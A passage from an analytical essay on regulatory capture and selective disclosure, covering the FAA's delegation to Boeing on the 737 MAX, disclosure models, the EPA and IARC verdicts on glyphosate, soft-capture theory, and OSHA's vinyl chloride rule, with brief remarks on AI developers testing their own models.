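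Tai acknowledges that the scheme has a weakness, because an industry that can influence an agency may also influence the politicians who choose its leaders. He thinks elected officials can sometimes resist where agency staff cannot. He also argues that the initial tilt can provide most of its benefit without being exactly right, although too strong a tilt would bias the rule the other way.

In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg raise a more basic objection to all these models. They argue that people create expertise through the political process and that it carries their values, whereas most studies of capture treat expertise as something that exists before politics and could be neutral. They examine the history of the standards that protect the US power grid from cyberattack, and the current debate over them.

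If they are right, cooperation can produce knowledge that neither side had at the start, which strengthens the case for regulators working closely with firms. But it also gives firms an earlier chance to influence the outcome. If power company engineers help decide which attacks count as realistic, a regulator may absorb their priorities along with their knowledge, and nobody will be able to say exactly what a fully informed but independent regulator would have done. An agency that leaves the technical work to firms also misses the chance to develop its own expertise.

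### How the FAA delegated work on the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a hard test of these arguments because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its job. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit of Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, checks on the agency's behalf that designs meet FAA requirements. In Dessein's terms, they could be good intermediaries because they have an engineer's access to the facts and a duty to represent the regulator.

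The FAA certified the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both planes had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the plane's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

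The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces what Boeing's representatives knew:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
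- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard about it from that person.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

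In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

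Dessein's case for delegation assumes that whoever knows the facts also makes the decision. Here the FAA kept the decision about the manual, but Boeing had the knowledge needed to make it. The agency therefore gave up some of its control without getting the better-informed decision that is supposed to justify delegation.

The representatives' position also made them poor intermediaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An outsider who looked only at their formal duties would have underestimated their bias towards Boeing. The company's interest in low costs was well known, but the FAA could not easily see how much it influenced an individual engineer with a particular concern.

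The committee criticized the FAA as well as Boeing's concealment. It found that the agency asked too few questions about pilot training and technical design, and that the agency's own offices communicated badly about systems such as MCAS. Boeing had no legal duty to share some of the information it withheld, such as the simulator result, and the committee took this as a strong argument for creating one.

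### Was it capture?

The committee attributed the FAA's failures to "regulatory capture". Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the agency's regulations.

The evidence for informational capture is strongest on MCAS. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing employees wanted to limit the FAA's scrutiny, and the agency later approved a manual without knowing how powerful the system had become. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires intent. It is less clear how much would have changed if the FAA had known. Its officials might have kept MCAS in the manual and demanded more training, or they might have accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem.

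Agency managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. The FAA had the relevant knowledge in these cases, so a lack of information cannot explain the decisions, which point to a different kind of influence. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff in 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought that the agency delegated too much certification work, and 49 per cent believed that it would not address safety concerns, a problem that better data from Boeing would not have solved.

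### What changed, up to 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane is safe to operate, and is the last step before delivery. Taking this job back did not give the agency good knowledge of what was happening in the factories. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes were not effective. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), the agency had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories, and its policy required only 18 audits a year, with more detailed ones every two years, to cover Boeing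 and all its suppliers.

The FAA has since cited its limited staff as a reason to delegate again. When it let Boeing resume issuing some certificates in September 2025, it said that this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends (FAA, 2025). This argument is reasonable if inspectors can learn more on the factory floor than by checking finished planes, and if the agency actually moves them there.

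The FAA also tested the arrangement by having Boeing and the agency issue certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality whether it or Boeing had issued them, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026. The test gave the agency its own results to compare with Boeing's, which it had lacked on MCAS. However, Boeing's staff must have known that the agency was watching, so the results are weaker evidence of how they will behave once it pays less attention.

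The trial also provides little evidence about the approval of new designs, where the MCAS failure occurred. The July decision covers individual aircraft and does not let Boeing certify the designs of the 737 MAX or 787 (Airways, 2026).

The approval of the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026 is better evidence of how the FAA now handles designs. It followed almost a decade of review, in which the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and the way pilots interact with the aircraft (FAA, 2026). The agency also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engines' anti-ice system, partly to meet the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. So the FAA has taken back some of the work in which Boeing's knowledge mattered most, while returning to Boeing a more routine task whose results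 the agency can check.

The FAA's ability to check manufacturers is still in doubt. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened another audit, partly because a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The auditors will examine the FAA's revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, as airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). They will also examine how the agency checks the quality systems that Boeing and other manufacturers use to monitor their suppliers.

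## Evidence that is true but selected by the firm

A firm that cannot fake evidence can often still choose which evidence to give a regulator. Boeing apparently never gave the FAA the results of its 2012 simulator test of MCAS, and it didn't have to falsify anything to withhold them. Withholding a bad result is simpler, but a firm can also bury it in more material than anyone will read.

Economic theory suggests that withholding evidence should not work. A seller who wants to convince a buyer that a product is good has to disclose everything, because a rational buyer would otherwise assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and Wu explains it in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (2022).

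### Why silence should count against the firm

Suppose a company has tested a new weedkiller and holds a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The company can show the grade or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The regulator knows the grade exists. The higher it expects the grade to be, the more widely it will allow the product to be used, and every company wants the widest use it can get.

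If no company disclosed its grade, the regulator would assume the average, which is 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing its grade. Once those companies do, only grades 1, 2 and 3 remain hidden, and the regulator should assume a 2. Now a company with a 3 gains by disclosing. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a company with a 2 discloses as well. Only a company with the worst grade has no reason to disclose, so the regulator can treat silence as a 1. Economists call this process "unravelling".

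This argument holds however biased the firm is. If the regulator knows that a car maker has verifiable evidence, it can learn everything from the company, even if the company is too biased for its advice to be worth hearing.

### When there may be nothing to show

The first step of the argument fails if the regulator does not know whether the company has any evidence. A silent company may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended his model in 1988. Their work was about managers and investors, but the reasoning also applies to firms and regulators.

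Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the firm has evidence of it with probability p. A firm without evidence cannot prove that it has none. The regulator judges each product by its expected quality, so the firm shows any result above some cutoff c and withholds the rest.

The regulator hears nothing from firms without evidence, who make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average quality of ½. It also hears nothing from firms that are hiding a result, who make up a share pc and have an average quality of c/2. Its best estimate for a silent firm is therefore

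[(1 − p)/2 + pc²/2] / [(1 − p) + pc].

A firm exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between showing its result and staying silent, so this estimate must equal c. Rearranging gives pc² + 2(1 − p)c − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

c = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

At p = 0.75, the cutoff is one-third. A quarter of all firms have no evidence, and another quarter hide results that average one-sixth. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart, so it assumes a result of one-third for all of them.

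| Chance that the firm has evidence | Results it withholds | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | worst 41% | 29% |
| 0.75 | worst 33% | 50% |
| 0.96 | worst 17% | 80% |
| 0.99 | worst 9% | 90% |

The share of results that firms can hide shrinks slowly as the regulator becomes surer that they have evidence. If firms have evidence 96 per cent of the time, they can still hide the worst sixth of their results. To reduce this to the worst 1 per cent, the regulator would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that the evidence exists.

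As with cheap talk, a regulator who understands the situation is right on average. At p = 0.75, the firms that hide results gain one-sixth on average, and the firms that have no evidence lose the same amount. In safety regulation, however, these errors may not cancel out. Approving a dangerous weedkiller may kill people, while restricting a harmless one inconveniences farmers and loses the maker some sales. The products whose results stay hidden are also the most dangerous ones.

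### Costs, trusting readers and the choice of studies

Disclosure can also cost the firm something, for example by revealing a formula to its competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such a cost also lets firms withhold bad news. In the example above, suppose every firm has evidence but showing it costs k on the same scale as quality. A firm at the cutoff c gets c − k if it discloses and c/2 if it does not, so c = 2k. If the cost is 0.05, firms therefore hide the worst tenth of results. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* considers several interested parties who each pay to report. Together, they typically never reveal everything, and the decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

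A regulator who takes silence at face value makes a more serious mistake, one that does tilt decisions towards firms. Suppose it assumes that a silent firm has no evidence, and so gives the product the average quality of 0.5. Firms will then hide any evidence of quality below 0.5. If firms have evidence 75% of the time (p = 0.75), the regulator's average estimate rises to about 0.59, although the true average is still 0.5. This overestimate equals p/8, so it is largest when firms always have evidence, which is also when a sceptical regulator would learn the most. The receivers in Cai and Wang's experiments discounted suspicious messages too little, and regulators may do the same with silence.

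A legal duty to prove harm before restricting a product has a similar effect, because a court may not accept a company's silence as proof. Pesticide law handles this better. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register a pesticide only if it finds that the product meets a safety standard, and it requires companies to submit certain studies. This makes a missing study easy to notice, but it doesn't help with studies the agency never asked for.

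A firm that discloses everything it knows can still choose what to investigate. Suppose one test detects a harmful product 60 per cent of the time, a cheaper test detects it 5 per cent of the time, and neither flags a harmless product. A harmful product has a 40 per cent chance of passing the better test once, but about a 60 per cent chance of passing the cheaper one ten times in a row. Ten clean results from the cheaper test are therefore weaker evidence of safety than one from the better test. If the cheaper test cannot detect the relevant kind of harm, repeating it provides no evidence that the product is free of that harm.

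Scepticism helps less with this problem, because a company that has avoided a test may know no more than the regulator does about what the test would have shown. AI developers have a similar choice when they decide how to test their own models.

### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced in 1974. Bayer acquired Roundup when it bought Monsanto in 2018. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA has concluded that it is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

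Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the evidence the two agencies used to judge whether glyphosate damages genetic material, which can cause cancer. He counted tests commissioned by companies that sell glyphosate separately from tests in the published literature. Benbrook has testified for people suing over Roundup, but his counts come from the agencies' own tables.

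| Material tested | Company tests with a positive result | Published tests with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |

IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed research and left out the unpublished company tests on which the EPA based much of its conclusion. The EPA's review covered 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables. It gave little weight to 24 of those 51 because they tested complete weedkillers, whose other ingredients can help glyphosate enter cells.

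Part of the gap comes from the choice of tests. Of the 95 company tests, 51 looked for mutations in bacteria, and all 51 were negative. This is among the cheapest kinds of genotoxicity test, and the EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Some of the repetition occurred because several companies sell glyphosate and each had to meet the agency's requirements. But Benbrook says that companies ran dozens of these tests after meeting the requirements, when they and regulators already widely expected a negative result. Scientists outside the industry more often looked for direct damage to DNA. They published 27 such tests of pure glyphosate, of which 23 were positive, while companies submitted two, both negative.

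By a rough estimate from Benbrook's figures, the choice of tests explains somewhat more than half of the gap between the published and company results. If the published tests of pure glyphosate had been divided among the types of test in the same proportions as the company tests, and each type had kept its own rate of positive results, about 30 per cent would have been positive instead of 67. Some of those rates depend on only two published tests, so the estimate could easily be far off.

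The gap also appears within a single type of test. Among tests in living mammals for micronuclei (small fragments left by damaged chromosomes), 1 of 29 company tests was positive, compared with 9 of 19 published ones. Companies may have withheld bad results, but Benbrook says there is no way to know how many tests they ran and never submitted, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model.

Interpretation may also explain some of the difference. Company reports sometimes record a response in the cells but classify the test as negative, for example on the grounds that the dose was too high. That can be a sound scientific judgement. Benbrook says it is generally unknown how regulators decide whether to accept such a classification.

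The published literature is selected as well. Researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer, argues in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that universities reward scientists for finding harm, and that a scientist who runs a thorough study and finds nothing will struggle to get grants. If Borgert is right, the true rate of positive results could be well below 67 per cent, even if companies have hidden some of their own positive results.

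The agencies also asked different questions. IARC assesses whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA assesses the risk from exposures it expects in practice. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, criticizes IARC for counting evidence that has little to do with real exposure, and argues that documents from the Monsanto lawsuits cast doubt on how IARC produced its report. Benbrook criticizes the EPA for focusing on residues in food, because people who spray weedkiller for a living can absorb far more.

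In a 2019 passage that Bayer quotes, the EPA argued that its evaluation was "more robust" than IARC's because IARC considered only published data. More studies help if the extra ones are a fair sample of what companies found, or if the agency can correct for how companies chose them. Otherwise, adding many negative tests could make the evidence less reliable.

### A review that Monsanto helped to write

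A regulator with hundreds of studies to read may start with someone else's summary, which a company can also influence. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". They thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions but did not list any as authors.

In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee planning another paper suggested saving money by having Monsanto do the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the employee recalled in the same email that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

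In *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes studied the review's influence on research papers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles. They found that it was among the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers on glyphosate, and that research papers and policy documents kept citing it without criticism after the emails became public. The review has 614 citations in the Web of Science database.

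Kaurov and Oreskes then asked the journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, to retract the review, which it did in November 2025. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, said that nobody had complained to him before. He wrote in the retraction notice that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the review without being credited as authors, and that Monsanto may have paid the named authors without their disclosing it. He also objected that the review's conclusions about cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed.

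Hidden authorship makes this kind of selection more effective. Withholding evidence works best on trusting readers, and readers are more likely to be trusting if they think university scientists chose the evidence. If they know that a company chose it, they have a reason to ask what is missing.

Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had appropriately disclosed Monsanto's role. Williams's college had said in 2017 that it found "no evidence" that he broke its rule against putting his name to ghost-written work. Borgert organized an editorial in which more than 60 researchers asked the journal to reverse the retraction. They argued that the evidence of ghost-writing was inconclusive and that nobody had shown the science to be wrong, but Van den Berg refused.

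Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that a publisher is investigating claims that two more reviews supporting glyphosate's safety, from 2013 and 2015, were ghostwritten. Kaurov considers them arguably more important to regulators than the 2000 review, and a 2018 EPA document cites both. David Kirkland, an author of the 2013 paper, denies that anyone ghostwrote it, and a co-author of the 2015 paper stands by its integrity. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and points out that the 2015 paper listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

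### Whether the selection changed the decision

The emails and the pattern in the company tests are good evidence that companies shaped part of what regulators read. A critic who claims that this led the EPA to a wrong decision would also have to show that the agency would have made a better decision with fuller evidence.

The EPA denies that the first of these points applies to the retracted review. It explains in *Glyphosate* that it does not rely directly on review articles and uses them only to find individual studies, which it then assesses for itself. It has considered more than 6,000 studies and says that the retraction has "no impact". The European Food Safety Authority gave a similar answer in 2017, saying that its experts had been "under no illusion" about the authors' links to companies and that the review articles in question were two of about 700 references on toxicity in mammals.

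Kaurov replied, in Ajasa's *A retracted study on Roundup reignites debate over its potential cancer risk*, that the EPA relies on many other papers that rely on the review. This is plausible, but counting citations cannot show whether it is true, because an agency can cite a paper without giving it weight, or absorb its conclusions through other papers without citing it.

Withholding also cannot explain why the EPA gave so little weight to the positive published tests, because anyone could read them. Four reviews commissioned by Monsanto cited 84 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables, while the EPA cited 51. The agency's conclusion on genotoxicity therefore depended heavily on how it weighed public evidence. Industry reviews may have influenced that weighing, but the EPA's focus on pure glyphosate and on food would also have led it to give the positive tests less weight.

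Whether the conclusion was wrong is a separate scientific question, and the best human evidence on it did not come from Monsanto. *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) describes a US government study that followed more than 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides. A 2018 analysis from that study found no association between glyphosate and any type of cancer. A 2019 analysis that combined several studies found a 41 per cent higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in the groups with the highest exposure. The EPA questioned the focus on those groups, but the analysis's lead author, who has also testified for plaintiffs, defended them as the obvious place to look for an effect.

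In *NRDC v. EPA* (2022), a US appeals court set aside the EPA's finding that glyphosate posed no risk to human health because the finding was in tension with parts of the agency's own analysis. The ruling was about how the EPA had justified its conclusion, and it doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer or that the agency would have reasoned better if companies had given it more studies.

Scientists disagree even when they start from the same evidence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) reports that three reviews of existing studies, released by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health in November 2026, linked glyphosate to cancer. The Center, which campaigns against the EPA's position, acknowledges that the reviewers found some inconsistency in the human studies. The blogger Health Nerd read the same reviews and concluded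 in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) that the data do not support much of a link.

The EPA is updating its own assessment. In August 2026 it published a list of the research it had found and asked the public for any relevant peer-reviewed studies it had missed, along with their underlying data (EPA, 2026). It expected to finish late in 2026, but a month later Neeley (2026) reported in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that the assessment was due early in 2027, and that the EPA and the health department planned to expand the evidence available for it. The August request may fill gaps in the agency's reading of the published literature, but it will not uncover tests that companies ran and never submitted.

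Lawsuits can sometimes reveal what a company left out, because a court can order it to hand over internal documents. The Monsanto emails became public this way. In June 2026, however, the Supreme Court blocked thousands of lawsuits accusing Roundup's maker of failing to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*, 2026). With fewer such cases, regulators will have fewer chances to learn what the company didn't show them.

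## Using the firm's figures instead of an independent measurement

The EPA defended its view of glyphosate partly by saying that it assesses individual studies itself. This takes staff and money, and a regulator can save both by passing along an assessment the industry has already made. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture when the industry's assessment is less accurate than the regulator's own would have been, and both sides gain from using it.

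In one of their examples, the Swedish government wanted its energy regulator in 2001 to regulate the quality of service of the roughly 180 electricity distributors it oversaw. The regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme of repayments for power cuts, which the distributors' trade association had written. When Parliament later asked again for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's scheme. The amounts may have been reasonable, but nobody had an independent figure to compare them with.

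### A company with a hidden cost

Agrell and Gautier's model has the same three parties as Laffont and Tirole's, and it runs in four steps:

1. A company learns whether it is cheap or expensive to run. The principal knows only the probability ν that it is cheap.
2. The principal offers the regulator a payment w for a report on the company's cost.
3. The regulator can spend m on a measurement, which gives the right answer with probability µR. This is more than one-half, which would be no better than tossing a coin.
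4. The principal reads the report and offers the company a choice of contracts, each with its own output and payment.

The report is soft evidence, whose quality the principal cannot verify.

Suppose a town gets a benefit of 10q − q²/2 from q units of water, and the water company's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4 a unit. A principal who knew the cost would order 8 units from a cheap company and 6 from an expensive one, and would pay only the cost of supplying them. A principal who didn't know it would have to leave a cheap company an information rent of 12, because the company could claim to be expensive and collect 4 a unit for 6 units that cost it only 2 each.

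The principal can reduce this rent by ordering less from a company that says it is expensive, which makes the lie less profitable. If the principal orders 4 units instead of 6, the rent falls from 12 to 8. The price of this saving is that a company that really is expensive supplies too little water. In general, the best order from an expensive company satisfies

S′(q) = high cost + (cost difference) × ν/(1 − ν),

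where S′(q) is the benefit of one more unit. In the example this becomes q = 6 − 2ν/(1 − ν).

A report helps by changing ν. If the source is right with probability µ, a report of "cheap" raises the probability that the company is cheap to

µν / [µν + (1 − µ)(1 − ν)],

which is simply µ when the two costs are equally likely. The principal then worries more about rent and cuts the order further. After a report of "expensive", the principal worries less and cuts it less.

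Suppose the regulator's measurement is right 75 per cent of the time (µR = 0.75), and the company can supply, at no cost to itself, a report that is right 60 per cent of the time (µF = 0.6). The table assumes that the principal knows how accurate each report is. The surplus is the town's benefit minus what the principal pays the company.

| Source of the report | Order from an expensive company after "cheap" | The same after "expensive" | Cheap company's expected rent | Principal's surplus before paying the regulator |
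|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 4 | 4 | 8.00 | 20.00 |
| Company (60% right) | 3 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 20.17 |
| Regulator (75% right) | 0 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 21.33 |

The regulator's own measurement is worth 1.33 to the principal, while the company's report is worth only 0.17. A low-cost company loses two-thirds of its rent if the regulator takes its own measurement, but less than a tenth if the regulator relies on the company's report.

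### Why the two sides need no agreement

Suppose the principal pays the regulator m for a report. The regulator spends all of it if it takes its own measurement, but keeps it if it passes on the company's report. The company also gains, so both act in their own interest without having to promise each other anything. Agrell and Gautier point out that a bribe would add only evidence that someone could later use against the regulator.

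The company would prefer the principal to have no report, since its rent would then be 8. It supplies one only because the regulator would otherwise measure, and its rent is 7.33 if it supplies the report but 2.67 if the regulator measures. The principal therefore has to keep paying m for measurement, even though nobody measures. If the payment were lower, the regulator would not be willing to measure, and the company would have no reason to supply a report.

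How much the public loses depends on whether the principal knows that the figures are the company's. A principal who thinks the regulator measured independently will order nothing from an expensive company after a report of "cheap", and this report is now wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of 25. The surplus falls to 19.2, which is less than the principal would get with no regulator, so the effect is that of strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms. A principal who knows the source gets 20.17 before paying the regulator, so the effect is that of weak capture as long as m is below 0.17.

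The company's expected rent is higher when the principal discounts the report properly (7.33) than when the principal trusts it too much (4.27), because a sceptical principal makes smaller cuts. The company therefore does not need to hide where the figures came from.

### Three responses

The principal can do without a regulator, tolerate soft capture and interpret the regulator's report accordingly, or pay the regulator in a way that makes measuring worthwhile.

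To do the last of these, the principal has to reward accuracy. The company's choice of contract eventually reveals its cost, so the principal can pay a bonus only when the report proves right. A regulator that measures earns the bonus 75 per cent of the time, and one that copies earns it 60 per cent of the time. The difference of 15 percentage points has to be worth at least m, so the bonus must be m/0.15, or about 6.7m. Since the regulator earns it three-quarters of the time, the expected payment is 5m. The general formula is

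expected payment = µR × m / (µR − µF).

The principal therefore pays five times what the measurement costs. The principal has to pay more as the company's report gets closer in accuracy to the regulator's own measurement, because copying the report then earns the bonus almost as often as measuring does.

The table shows what is left for the principal when m is 0.1. If soft capture were impossible, the figure would be 21.23.

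| Response | Company's report 60% right | Company's report 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Tolerate soft capture | 20.07 | 20.66 |
| Pay for accuracy | 20.83 | 19.83 |

The principal should pay for accuracy when the company's report is the poorer one, but accept the company's figures when it is the better one, because the extra accuracy is then worth less than the bonus. Agrell and Gautier prove that, in general, tolerating soft capture is best when the company's report is good enough to justify the regulator's pay and the regulator's own measurement would not be much better. If measurement is expensive, the principal may have to do without a regulator. At m = 0.3 and a report that is right 60 per cent of the time, having no regulator is the best of the three options, although an honest regulator would have been well worth its cost.

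Paying for accuracy also brings bribery back. A regulator with a bonus at stake will no longer copy the company's figures for free, so a low-cost company has a reason to bribe it. The principal then has to outbid the company. If a fraction k of any bribe reaches the regulator after the costs of hiding it, the expected payment in the example rises from 5m to 5m + 4k. With m at 0.1 and k at 0.25, paying for accuracy leaves only 19.83, and tolerating soft capture becomes the best choice even with the poorer report.

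In Agrell and Gautier's 2017 version of the model, the company sometimes supplies a worthless report and otherwise leaves the regulator to measure. Pflüger (2020), in *Soft regulatory capture*, points out that the company does better to supply a mediocre report every time. If the company supplied pure noise 60 per cent of the time, the reports would again be right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the principal could make the regulator measure for 3m instead of 5m. The regulator would have less to lose by measuring, because it would already be measuring in the other 40 per cent of cases.

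### Why a regulator's ability matters even when it doesn't measure

A company that can choose the quality of its report will want the report to be as uninformative as possible without leading the principal to pay the regulator to measure. If the regulator does measure, the company will lose most of its rent.

How good this is depends on the regulator. The table keeps m at 0.1 and assumes no bribery.

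| Accuracy of the regulator's own measurement | Accuracy the company has to offer | Cheap company's rent | Principal's surplus after paying the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 70% | 60% | 7.3 | 20.1 |
| 75% | 67% | 5.9 | 20.4 |

In the last two rows, the regulator measures nothing and passes on the company's report, but that report is more informative when the regulator could have measured better itself. In the first row, the regulator is too weak to pressure the company into telling it anything useful, and the principal does best by dismissing the regulator.

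This is the most useful result in the model. If the model is right, a government that cut an agency's analysts because the agency always used industry figures would make those figures worse. The same reasoning applies to any official who relies on results that a firm could have made more or less informative, including an AI developer's tests of its own models.

Agrell and Gautier think that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has moved some way in this direction. It shifted resources from technical analysis to site inspections and, in their view, keeps its analysts mainly as a threat. That threat depends on having staff who could carry it out, but between 1971 and 2004 OSHA's staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100, while the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million.

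### What the model leaves out

Agrell and Gautier describe the company's information as biased, but the report in their model is only imprecise. It makes a high-cost company look low-cost as often as the reverse. A real company would slant its report to look high-cost to a price regulator or safe to a bank supervisor. As with cheap talk, decisions would then favour the company if the principal underestimated the slant.

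The principal in the model also knows exactly how accurate each report is. A legislature that cannot tell who produced a report is unlikely to know this. In the example, overrating the company's report turned a small gain into a loss.

The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out any decline in the regulator's skills over time. In practice, people who spend ten years only passing on other people's measurements will probably become worse at making their own. The company could then supply poorer reports, and soft capture that was worth tolerating at the start might no longer be. In the model, the regulator is also the principal's only source of information, which excludes unions, competitors and academics who might contradict the company.

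Few governments pay an agency for each report, and fewer pay it a bonus for accuracy, so the saving m is easier to recognise as time, effort and trouble avoided. Agrell and Gautier suggest that a regulator who departs from the firm's figures can expect the firm to scrutinise the decision and appeal against it. They cite research by Leaver on US state utility commissions, which suggests that less able regulators set more generous price caps when their terms are shorter. This is consistent with soft capture, because an official with little time finds it harder to produce a figure as good as the firm's. It is also consistent with Leaver's own explanation, that less able regulators fear complaints that would expose their mistakes.

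Many officials would also dislike passing off a company's work as their own. Pflüger models this dislike as a fixed loss to the regulator. If the loss exceeds m, the regulator always measures and soft capture disappears. A smaller loss has no effect until the principal starts to reward accuracy, and then it reduces the bonus needed. Pflüger also considers an outside auditor who can discover whether the regulator did the work, but not the company's true cost. If copying saves the regulator 0.1 and the penalty for it is 1, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough to deter it. Soft capture is therefore most likely where nobody checks how a regulator arrived at its figures.

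### The cost of controlling vinyl chloride

Agrell and Gautier's most extreme example is OSHA's regulation of vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. In October 1974, OSHA lowered the limit on workers' average exposure over an eight-hour shift from 500 parts per million to 1. According to Agrell and Gautier, the agency relied on an estimate by "industry consultants" that this would cost $1 billion. Companies actually spent between $228 million and $278 million.

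For these figures they cite the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, but it gives a different account. The $1 billion came from OSHA's technical consultant, probably the firm behind Foster D. Snell's *Appendices to Preliminary Report* (1974), part of an economic study of the proposed rule that the agency commissioned. OSHA published no estimate of its own. It imposed the limit even though both the consultant and the industry thought it infeasible.

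So OSHA did not simply repeat the industry's figure and act on it, but the companies' pessimism may have affected the timetable. OSHA gave them up to seven years to install all the necessary equipment, and they complied in about 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks that without a more independent analysis, OSHA was vulnerable to the industry's account of the difficulties. The industry and the consultant had also submitted their estimates after the public hearings, when outsiders had little chance to challenge them.

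An independent analyst might not have done much better. In 1974 no plant had shown how to reach the new limit. Part of the solution, a process for stripping vinyl chloride out of the plastic, came onto the market within a year of the rule, and nobody had predicted it. The companies may have believed what they told OSHA. They also don't seem to have exploited the long deadline, since they finished more than five years early.

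Several later estimates were too high as well, though OSHA made these itself.

| Rule and industry | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | $1 billion in total (consultant) | $228–278 million |
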